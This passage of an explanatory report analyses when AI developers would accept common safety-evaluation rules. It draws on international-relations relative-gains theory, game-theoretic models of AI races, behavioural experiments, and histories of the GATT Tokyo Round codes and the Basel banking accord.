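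In his 1993 exchange with Snidal and Powell, Grieco objected that the assumptions behind Snidal's result let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that he said did not rely on those assumptions, as Grieco and colleagues record. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result depends on two inaccurate assumptions, one of which concerns what a relative gain is measured against. The choice of measure can change the answer. If a rule gave A and B 3 each, they would go from 10 and 6 to 13 and 9. The gap would still be 4, but A's lead over B would fall from 67% to 44%, so a leader that thinks in percentages would feel that it had lost ground.

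### Whether a rival can use its gain against the loser

Grieco's formula treats k as one of the party's preferences. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) attributes the concern to the party's situation instead. The states in its model want only to do as well as possible for themselves over time. If an attacker would lose more than it could win, a state that has gained less than its partner has nothing to fear and cooperates. If attacking is worthwhile, a partner that has pulled ahead may attack, so a state with the same preferences refuses a deal it would otherwise have taken.

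In a commercial version with A and B, suppose that after the rule takes effect B can challenge A, perhaps with a price war, and that a successful challenge transfers 4 from A to B. B's chance of success is its share of the two companies' combined value, which is 6 out of 16 (37.5%) without the rule and 9 out of 20 (45%) with it. B therefore expects to gain 1.5 from a challenge without the rule and 1.8 with it, and it attacks only if the challenge costs less than this expected gain.

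| Cost of a challenge to B | When B attacks | A expects without the rule | A expects with the rule | A's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | 10 | 11 | Accepts |
| 1.6 | Only with the rule | 10 | 9.2 | Refuses |
| 1 | With or without it | 8.5 | 9.2 | Accepts |
| 1, and A can lose everything | With or without it | 6.25 | 6.05 | Refuses |

In every row, A cares only about its own total. It refuses in the second row because the rule makes B just strong enough to attack. It accepts in the third row because B would attack even without the rule, and accepting gives A extra value. In the last row, a successful attack now takes everything A has, so the gain of 1 no longer makes up for the higher risk. A state that fears conquest is in a similar position, but most companies are not.

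Powell's approach helps explain why the same government can share research with one country but withhold it from another that would gain no more from it. In the 1993 exchange, Grieco called the model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for caring about relative gains. For example, a stronger partner may be able to demand better terms in the next negotiation without threatening force.

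*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues, drawing on Powell, that the contrast between absolute and relative gains obscures more than it reveals. Its example is a dispute between India and China in which accepting the status quo lets China keep what it has and leaves India with less than it wants. When two parties divide a fixed thing, one party's share is the other's loss, so whether they care about relative gains is not a separate question. Some of what AI developers compete for is fixed in this way, since only one company can be first on an index or win a given contract. Other things can grow for everyone, such as the number of hospitals willing to use AI. A developer may therefore seem very concerned about its rivals on one issue and unconcerned on another without any change in k, its sensitivity to relative gains.

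### Whether an advantage grows

John Matthews (1996), in *Current Gains and Future Outcomes*, argued that states worry about relative gains when an advantage in one round makes it easier to win the next. If gains in one round don't affect later rounds, a state can accept a partner's larger gain.

Suppose the rule gives A a one-time gain of 1 but reduces its lead by 2 units, and each unit of lead is worth 0.2 to A in every later round. A loses 0.4 in the next round. If rivals tend to catch up anyway, so that the lost lead would have halved each round, A's losses are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. These never total more than 0.8, so A should sign. If the lost lead would have lasted, A loses 0.4 every round, and its total losses exceed the gain after three rounds. If the lost lead would have doubled each round, they exceed the gain after two.

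Fearon studied a similar problem between states in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Two states bargain repeatedly over territory, and the land each holds after one round determines its odds of winning a war in the next. A state that makes a concession loses territory and also becomes less able to defend the rest. Common evaluation rules could work the same way if the first version of a rule determined who writes the second. A developer that let its rivals run the standards body might later face tests that suit their models better than its own.

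Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, accepted that states sometimes worry about relative gains but argued that institutions can ease the worry by showing how the gains are being shared. A government that knows its partner's military spending doesn't have to assume the worst. Similarly, a standards body that published how long it held each company's model would let the leading company check whether the rule was delaying it more than its rivals. But the figures would help only if they were reassuring, because a leader whose fears were confirmed would have more reason to leave the agreement.

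An agreement can address concern about a rival's gain by letting members renegotiate. The Knowt notes credit Grieco with advising that states will commit more readily if they know they can leave or reopen a deal when the gap in gains becomes dangerous. An evaluation rule could expire after two years, or require a vote if one developer's delays exceeded everyone else's by a set number of days. This would weaken enforcement, as with any rule that members don't expect to last.

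### What people do in experiments

Psychologists have designed games that reveal k, which nobody can observe directly. In the "maximising difference" game, two players each choose to cooperate or compete. They get 6 points each if both cooperate and nothing if both compete. If only one competes, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Competing never earns a player more points than cooperating, so only a wish to be ahead (or to avoid being behind) can explain it. By Grieco's formula, a player who expects the other to cooperate will compete if k is above 0.2, since 5 + 5k is then more than 6. *Reward and score feedback as determinants of cooperative and competitive game behavior* (Charles McClintock and Steven McNeel, 1966) found that students often competed, and did so more when they could see both players' running scores.

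Surveys have found similar results for income. In *Is more always better?*, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998) questioned 257 staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. About half would rather earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000 than earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. If we treat these incomes as gains, that choice implies a k above 0.4, close to the 0.5 at which A refuses the rule. But the answers depended on the good. Respondents cared much less about having more holiday than others, for instance. The choices were also hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by making them.

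Evidence about trade is closer to the dispute between the United States and China. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) asked Americans whether they supported a trade policy, varying which country would gain or lose from it. Some of those who saw trade as a competition between nations preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt the other country to one that helped both. Powell's model would predict less concern about the other country's gain, because the survey gave that country no means of using it against the United States. A government that answers to such voters may have a high k even if its officials don't.

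The experiments most relevant to AI developers put people in the place of managers. In *Competitor Orientation* (1996), J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy asked participants to choose a pricing strategy. When participants were shown a competitor's profits, over 40% were willing to give up some of their own company's profit to beat or harm the competitor. *Competitor Orientation* also compared 20 large American companies over several decades and found that companies aiming for market share were less profitable than those aiming for profit. Twenty companies are too few to show that the aim caused the lower profits. Still, the experiment suggests that a published ranking of AI models could make developers more concerned about their rivals' gains, since they see their rivals' scores every few weeks.

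### Does the theory fit companies?

Realists derived this concern from the danger of war, which companies don't face from one another. A company that loses to its rivals may shrink or be bought. Its investors lose money, but its engineers find other jobs and courts still enforce its contracts. So for a typical company, a rival's gain should matter only as far as it affects the company's own profits.

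Owners may even welcome a rival's gain. Google and Amazon have both invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so they share in its success while competing with it. If A owned a fifth of B, A's shareholders would receive 0.6 from B's gain of 3, which would bring their total gain to 1.6 and leave 2.4 for B's other owners. A would then refuse the rule only if its k were above 2. Large funds that own shares in several developers have even less reason to care which one is ahead.

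Some people in AI want their company to lead for reasons other than profit. A founder who believes that AI will be safer if a careful company builds it first has a reason to guard that company's lead, and founders of competing companies can each believe this about their own company. OpenAI's 2018 charter, by contrast, promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A company that meant to keep that promise would have a k of zero or less towards any rival it judged to fit that description.

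Even so, a developer that cares only about money may behave as if it had a high k, if its current position affects its later profit. Customers, investors and AI research tools could each make current position matter for later profit.

Customers matter most in a winner-take-most market, where a slightly better product gets far more of the sales. Suppose the numbers in the example measure each product's strength, and total sales equal their sum, which is 16 without the rule and 20 with it. If customers divide in proportion to strength, A's sales rise from 10 to 11. If they divide in proportion to the square of strength, the better product gets more than its proportional share, and A's sales rise from 11.8 to 12.0. With the cube, A's sales fall from 13.2 to 12.9, so A refuses the rule purely out of self-interest.

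A small lead in AI doesn't yet obviously let a company lock up the market. If it did, the frequent changes of leader on Epoch AI's index would be surprising. People are probably slower to leave consumer apps than services such as OpenRouter, since they get used to one app and may not notice when another becomes slightly better. An office that has built its work around one company's agents may be even slower to switch. Concern about a rival's gain should therefore be weaker where customers can switch easily.

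A lead can also make capital cheaper. If a developer needs $20 billion and investors value it at $200 billion including the new money, it has to sell 10% of itself. If it falls behind and they value it at $160 billion, it has to sell 12.5%. If it raises less money instead, it can buy less computing power, and its next model may be worse. This is the kind of cumulative loss Matthews described. But the rise in Z.ai's shares suggests that investors don't insist on first place. A shared rule might also help every developer raise money by lowering the chance of a sudden government ban like the one on Claude Fable 5.

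An advantage could grow fastest in AI research, because a better model can help build its successor. If this feedback widens leads by 5% a month, 30 days lost today become 54 days after a year. If rivals copy and catch up so that leads narrow by 10% a month, the same 30 days shrink to about eight. The dispute over how much a lead is worth is largely about which of these scenarios is closer to the truth. The short leads on Epoch AI's index and the shrinking gap in cybersecurity suggest that leads are narrowing, or at least not widening. But those measures cover only released models, and a widening lead might appear first in models that companies have not released.

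Whether a developer accepts a rule depends as much on the type of rule as on the strength of the feedback. A developer that expects strong feedback could readily accept a rule that only delays public release but oppose one that covers internal use or reveals its research methods to rivals.

The same expectation also makes a rule more valuable. A developer that thinks AI will soon speed up its own development has more to lose from falling behind, but also more to fear from a rival that handles such a system badly. It would therefore put both k and V higher in the formula than a developer that expects slow progress. Perhaps people who agree about the technology disagree about the rule because they differ over whether a competitor's lead or a competitor's accident is the greater danger.

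The k of a developer's government matters as well as the developer's own. An American company might accept a rule that let a Chinese rival catch up by a month, if the rival sold little in its markets. Officials in Washington might still object on national security grounds. A state that treats AI as a source of military power is much closer to Grieco's original case than any company is, and it can block a rule that all the companies want.

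### What raises or lowers the concern

Payments and a fear of accidents mainly change V and W, the gains on each side. The conditions below affect k itself or the weight given to a particular rival's gain. Grieco named several of them, and the others follow from the arguments about force, numbers and cumulative advantage.

The concern is stronger when:

- the rival is an old adversary, or the subject is security rather than prosperity
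- the rival can cheaply use its gain to attack the party or extract better terms from it
- an advantage in one round helps to win the next, as it might in AI research
- skills or money gained in one field are easy to use in another
- the party's position is already declining
- one rival accounts for most of what the party worries about.

The concern is weaker when:

- the parties are long-term allies against a common danger
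- many rivals matter about equally, and most of them gain nothing from the deal
- one party is so far ahead that the other's gain can't threaten it, a condition that Lieshout adds to Grieco's
- rivals soon catch up whatever the party does
- the party owns part of its rival, or the same investors own both.

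## What do models of competition between AI developers predict?

Grieco's formula takes each side's gain as given. Formal models of AI competition also include how rivals respond to each other. Each model specifies who competes, what they can choose and what each competitor gets from every combination of choices. The solution is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own choice.

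### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

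A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures hostility between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. Weighing these effects, each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. Safety therefore falls as hostility (e) or the number of teams (n) rises. More teams make each one less careful because a team that would probably have lost anyway risks little by cutting safety. Snidal, by contrast, expected concern about a rival's gain to weaken as numbers grow.

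The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its rival is close does the same to stay ahead. Adding teams generally increases the danger, but it can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, because then only weak teams cut corners and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

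When all teams have full information, the leading team chooses the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt the second team to overtake it. That level equals its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and hostility of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. If a disclosure rule halved the lead by helping the second team copy the leader's methods, the leader's safety would fall to 0.2.

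A rule that required complete safety from both teams would work much better. The leader would still win, and expected payoffs would rise from 0.4 to 1 for the leader and from 0.2 to 0.5 for the follower. In this model, the leader is happy to comply, but the follower is tempted to cheat because it could win by secretly cutting its safety to just under 0.8, for an expected payoff of about 0.8. In the earlier example of A and B, the leader had less to lose by breaking the deal because the rule shrank its lead, whereas here the rule slows both teams equally.

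### The follower's gamble

A close race is dangerous in that model, but it can also be safer than an uneven one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states competing to deploy a risky technology. In each round, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and a disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1.

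In a simplified single round, the follower can deploy now or wait. If it waits, it will certainly lose, which does it a harm of e, on a scale where a disaster is 1. If it deploys, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing without a disaster and losing anyway, so its expected harm is 0.2 + 0.5e. If e is 0.3, the expected harm of deploying is 0.35, so the follower waits. If e is 0.6, the expected harm is 0.5 from deploying and 0.6 from waiting, so it deploys. But if its chance of winning were only 5% and the chance of disaster were still 20%, the expected harm of deploying would be 0.65, and it would wait even with e at 0.6.

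The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* has the same pattern. A follower that is only moderately hostile, or too weak to have much chance, holds back unless it catches up. A very hostile follower with a real chance cuts corners on safety. If it catches up, the danger to both states falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A common rule that shrinks the lead could therefore make a very hostile follower more careful, or prompt a weaker or less hostile one to join the race.

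Making the technology safer can also lead states to deploy more dangerous versions of it. In one worked case, with e at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither deploys while one is behind, and both use a safer version if they are level. A safety fix that cut the risk from just over 20% to just under 17% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Similarly, passing an evaluation might encourage a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

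The gap between leader and follower can also be the basis of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap is within certain limits.

### When does it pay to comply?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, identified five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI. In their simplest model, two developers each choose whether to comply or cheat. A developer complies if

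p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

where p is the probability, in its view, that its rival will comply. Its payoff is a if both comply, b if it alone complies, c if it alone cheats, and d if both cheat.

If a is 3, b is 0, c is 2 and d is 1, the developer complies when p is above 50%. Raising p can bring about cooperation, and changing any of the four payoffs can lower the level of trust required.

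| Factor | How it might arise under an evaluation rule | Change in the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Embedded evaluators confirm that the rival complies | p rises | 50% |
| Shared upside | Hospitals buy more AI once everyone tests | a: 3 → 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A developer may stop complying if its rival does | b: 0 → 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | Buyers refuse untested models | c: 2 → 1 | 33% |
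| Shared downside | Governments would answer an accident with a ban on everyone | d: 1 → 0.5 | 33% |

Both trust and distrust can reinforce themselves, because a developer has more reason to comply when it sees its rival comply and less when it doesn't. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be harder between close competitors, because each gains more by cheating while the other complies. They also listed "an unwarranted focus on relative gains and losses" among the misconceptions that companies should correct. Powell's and Matthews's arguments suggest that this focus is sometimes warranted.

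If cheating alone pays 5 instead of 2, trust is no longer enough in a single round, because cheating pays more whatever the rival does. Repetition can solve this. Suppose each developer complies until the other cheats, then cheats in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger. Let the discount factor, δ, be what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. Complying for ever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating pays 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

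δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A developer with a discount factor of 0.9 easily meets this condition, since complying is worth 30 to it and cheating is worth 14. But if every round also has a 50% chance of ending the contest for good, perhaps because one developer gets so far ahead that the others give up, the discount factor is effectively 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Complying is then worth 5.5 and cheating 5.8, so cooperation fails. With this developer's discount factor, cooperation fails whenever the chance of ending is above 44%.

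Slow detection also makes cooperation harder. If a cheater can collect a payoff of 5 in each of two rounds before its rival notices, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.71.

Askell and colleagues noted that very rapid AI progress would make competition more like a single-round game. A developer that expects a decisive breakthrough soon has little reason to protect its reputation for keeping agreements.

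The cause of the ending also matters, because a danger that arises only from racing helps sustain compliance with the rule. Suppose the contest never ends while both developers comply, but each round of cheating brings a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, complying is then worth 30 and cheating still only 5.8.

### Racing and pacing under a shared danger

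*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that face a danger of this kind. At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress at rate α and falls with its rival's progress at rate β.

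Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous it is to exceed the threshold. If the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between these limits, both are equilibria. When α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed (g = 0.5), the limits are 0.5 and 1.

Between the limits, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one example with a disaster rate of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a racing rival would get 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slowed down and 0.3448 if it raced. It therefore races for about 1.5% more, although both firms would prefer to slow down together. A credible common rule could help here just by changing what each firm expects the other to do.

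In the pacing equilibrium, the leader can voluntarily give up its whole lead. It holds back until the follower catches up, and then both advance only as fast as safety improves. The leader cares only about its own profit, but it profits more from a safe tie than from a dangerous lead. If safety is too far behind, the leader would give up too much profit by waiting, so it keeps racing.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide its progress for six months, and safety advances at half the firm's top speed, the firm can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may survive only if the delay before a rival reacts is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators would help by shortening it. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increased the danger, but the teams in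 their model choose only once, so they learn only how close the race is. Firms that keep making choices can also use the information to respond to a breach.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. In its model, three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

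In a model with three labs, a lab that acts alone counts only a third of the danger it adds, because the other two bear the rest. It accepts another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N = 3 is the number of labs, r = 0.25% is the monthly discount rate, π = 0.5 is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain, and κ = 0.075 measures how much a month's head start helps to win the prize. This threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, one of the labs wins the prize whatever their shared pace, so a cut of 0.25% is enough to justify the delay.

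| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows almost to a stop | 35% at each rival | 57% |
| Every lab spends 25% on safety instead of 5%, with no limit on speed | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 6% |

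The third row most closely matches an evaluation rule that makes labs do more safety work but doesn't limit their speed. The labs cancel part of the benefit by racing faster. Gan therefore expects audits like those in the September 2026 accord to lower the risk without slowing the race.

These figures describe a scenario. The 75% comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the racing risk is 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a far smaller reduction. If the racing risk is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. The labs' payoffs also leave out what they earn from customers along the way.

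The labs in Gan's model are identical, so none has a lead to lose under a common rule. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two evenly matched players, so neither model can show what a leader would demand for giving up its advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a frontrunner and a laggard. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, and racing lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.85. If that means a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, a racer can expect at most 0.85. When W is 0.1, even the loser of a safe contest gets 0.9, so neither player wants to break a moratorium, however far apart they are.

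### Rules that shift the work, and promises with penalties

Much AI reaches customers through a second company, such as a medical software firm that adapts a general model for hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies how a minimum safety standard affects the two companies. The developer first makes its model safe to some degree, then the second company makes it safer, and they share the revenue.

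In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. If they split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25. Three different rules give these results:

| Minimum standard | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49, for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
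| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak rule lowers safety because the developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 alone if necessary. The developer therefore adds nothing and takes half the revenue. In this example, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist has the same effect.

Both companies profit from the stricter pair of standards. Without the rule, each would like the other to do more but gets only half the revenue from its own extra work, so each stops short of the stricter standard. The rule makes their promises binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest could explain why some companies ask for regulation.

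That explanation applies better to partners than to rivals. The two companies share revenue, so neither loses when the other gains. When firms compete for the same customers, a minimum standard can cost the leader money, as in the models of Ronnen and of Crampes and Hollander. The simple version also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, for which the evidence is weak so far.

Binding promises could also come from the developers themselves. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory, in which competitors copy strategies that do well. A blanket penalty for fast development can be excessive because it may also stop work that was worth the risk. The paper instead proposes letting developers choose whether to make a binding agreement to act safely, with sanctions from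 their peers or an institution for those who break it. This led to socially beneficial outcomes in all the short races the paper considered.

The result depends on the sanctions. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, a penalty of more than 2 that was certain to be imposed would make it unprofitable to cheat a compliant rival even once. Han and colleagues did not model company promises that carry no penalty.

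### Do people and companies behave this way?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a racing game in pairs. In every round, each player chose either safe development, worth one step, or unsafe development, worth one and a half steps and a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

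Players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. Players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the rival's last move, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had done so. This fits models in which developers comply as long as others do.

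The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen safe development, those further ahead made fewer unsafe choices. But this result was barely significant when the analysis included each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant without it (p = 0.113). The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions failed. And because a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, the experiment can't show how people treat a danger they share with a rival.

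Language models would make poor substitutes for the volunteers. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested frontier models in the same race and found that their strategies were more extreme than people's.

None of these models uses numbers estimated from how real developers have behaved. Some events loosely fit the models. For example, OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, as a developer that matches its rival's cooperation would. But a company that expected the promise to be only a small burden might have done the same.

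Anthropic's six-week training delay may be a better test, because it sets Anthropic back and no rival has to copy it. In Gan's main scenario, rivals don't respond to a slight slowdown by one lab and respond only partly to a drastic one. If OpenAI and Google slowed down by a similar amount, that would look more like Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. Their training schedules are private, though, so outsiders may have to infer whether they slowed down from release dates months later.

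## What happened elsewhere when common rules took away an advantage?

Other industries have had common rules that threatened someone's advantage, in some cases for decades, so researchers can check what the rules did as well as who signed them. In trade and banking, governments bargained over who would lose. In nuclear power and chemicals, companies wrote the rules themselves after an accident frightened the public, and only the nuclear companies seem to have changed much as a result.

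### Trade: the Tokyo Round codes

A government can keep out foreign goods without charging a tariff. If it requires its own laboratories to retest every imported refrigerator, foreign manufacturers pay for testing twice and wait longer to sell. In the Tokyo Round, trade talks that ended in 1979, governments agreed on several codes to limit such barriers. Grey's *The GATT "Codes" on "Non-Tariff Measures"* describes the main codes, which cover technical standards, import licences, customs valuation, government purchasing and subsidies. Thirty-two countries initially signed the Standards Code, which dealt with technical rules and testing.

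Kemper (1980), writing for the World Bank, pointed out that the codes' improved rules applied only to signatories, so a country that didn't sign would lose the benefits. This gave small countries a reason to join. It put much less pressure on the United States and the European Community, because no code would have been worth much without them.

The two were close allies that traded constantly and expected to continue. If cheating were the main obstacle to cooperation, they should have cooperated well, so Grieco used the codes to test his theory of relative gains in *Cooperation among Nations* (1990). He tracked the codes from 1980 to 1987 and asked whether governments obeyed the rules, settled their disputes and managed to write further rules. The same governments had signed all the codes under the same trade system, so neither factor could explain why some codes worked better than others.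 Grieco concluded that governments' fear of unequal gains explained the failures better than their fear of cheating did.

In 1987 the European Community was preparing to ban meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The United States challenged the ban under the Standards Code and asked for a group of technical experts to examine it. The Community blocked the request, arguing that the code covered a product's characteristics, not how farmers produced it. AI developers could easily argue in the same way over whether a rule covers only the finished model or also how a company trains it.

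Grieco's evidence also fits other explanations. A government that resists a stronger code may just be bargaining for a bigger share. Helen Milner (1992) objected in *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations* that Grieco and other scholars of cooperation had neglected domestic politics. A government might refuse to open its telephone contracts to foreign bidders because local manufacturers lobby against it, without considering American power at all.

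Governments later combined the rules on technical barriers with most of the other agreements of the new World Trade Organization, and from 1995 every member had to accept them all. So a country that expected to lose from the testing rules could make up the loss elsewhere, such as in farming or textiles. AI developers negotiating only about evaluations have fewer concessions to offer one another.

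### Banking: the Basel Accord

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors lose anything. Capital makes a bank safer, but owners expect a return on it. If they want 10% a year, a bank with $4 of capital behind every $100 of loans has to make 40 cents of profit on those loans, and a bank with $8 has to make 80 cents. The first bank can therefore charge borrowers less.

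In the 1980s, Japan's capital rules were lenient, and its banks had captured more than a third of international lending. According to Oatley's *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*, the nine largest American banks had lent 140% of their capital to Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which then couldn't pay. Congress agreed to put $8.4 billion into the International Monetary Fund to help with the crisis, but demanded higher capital requirements for American banks in return. The banks complained that this would put them even further behind the Japanese, so Congress tied the higher requirements to an international agreement.

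The United States first agreed on a common capital standard with Britain, in January 1987. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking* reported that analysts expected the two countries to lobby Japan next. Together they controlled access to New York and London, where any bank with international ambitions had to do business, so Japan could no longer count on keeping both its old rules and its access to those markets. Japan joined the Basel Accord, which the leading industrial countries completed in 1988. The accord set minimum capital at 8% of a bank's loans and other assets, adjusted for risk.

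Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that the accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American politicians wanted to move income from Japanese banks to American ones, and got an agreement only after using American financial power to remove the option of leaving things as they were. For example, suppose a company is worth 10 now and would be worth 8 under a common rule. It will refuse the rule if it can stay at 10. But if its rivals can reduce its value to 6 for refusing, it will sign and accept a loss of 2. Its signature is therefore very weak evidence that it benefits from the rule.

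The rival view is that regulators everywhere had a common interest in stability. Banks lend to one another across borders, so one large failure can bring down others, yet a regulator that tightens its rules alone drives business abroad. Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), gave weight both to regulators' shared belief that banks needed more capital and to American and British power. The two accounts are compatible up to a point, because a rule can make every country's banks safer even when those who write it choose the version that hurts their competitors most.

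If the aim was to transfer money from Japanese banks to American ones, though, investors didn't expect it to work. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, estimated that the accord raised the wealth of Japanese banks' shareholders by 31.63% and had no significant effect on shareholders elsewhere. An earlier study of large, publicly traded banks, *The wealth effects of the risk based capital requirement*, found that share prices generally fell when regulators announced their plan, and fell most at banks that were short of capital.

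The accord's terms may explain part of the puzzle. Japanese banks owned many shares in other companies, and the accord let them count 45% of the unrealised gains on those shares towards their capital. This made the 8% much easier to reach while the stock market was booming. When prices fell after 1989, those gains shrank, which reduced the banks' capital. Ito and Sasaki found in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior* that between 1990 and 1993 banks with lower capital ratios tended to lend less and to issue more subordinated debt, a kind of borrowing that also counted as capital.

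Some Japanese banks then gave up their international business, since purely domestic banks had to meet only a 4% capital requirement. *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) also describes a 1998 law through which the government let banks revalue their land, which increased their capital on paper, contrary to the international standard. The threat of exclusion had persuaded Japan to sign the accord, but it was much less effective in getting Japan to follow the spirit of the accord ten years later.

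Banks did end up with more capital. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the evidence for the Basel Committee, reports that the average capital ratio at large banks in the leading industrial countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. It's harder to say how much of the rise the accord caused, or whether the banks became any safer. Oatley points out that a loan to a company with the highest credit rating required as much capital as a loan to a heavily indebted start-up. Suppose that each loan is for $100 and requires $8 of capital, and that before any defaults the safe one earns $1 a year and the risky one $3. The bank makes 12.5% a year on its capital from the safe loan and 37.5% from the risky one. Banks therefore had a reason to choose the worst loans in each category, and to package their good loans into securities and move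 them off their books. The Federal Reserve estimated that these securities amounted to more than a quarter of total assets at the ten largest American banks.

Regulators saw the problem but were slow to fix it because each proposed correction would help some banks and hurt others. German officials delayed publication of the revisions to protect advantages their banks had under the original accord. European governments objected to letting banks use their own risk models because American banks already had them. The committee didn't agree on a replacement until 2004.

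### Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

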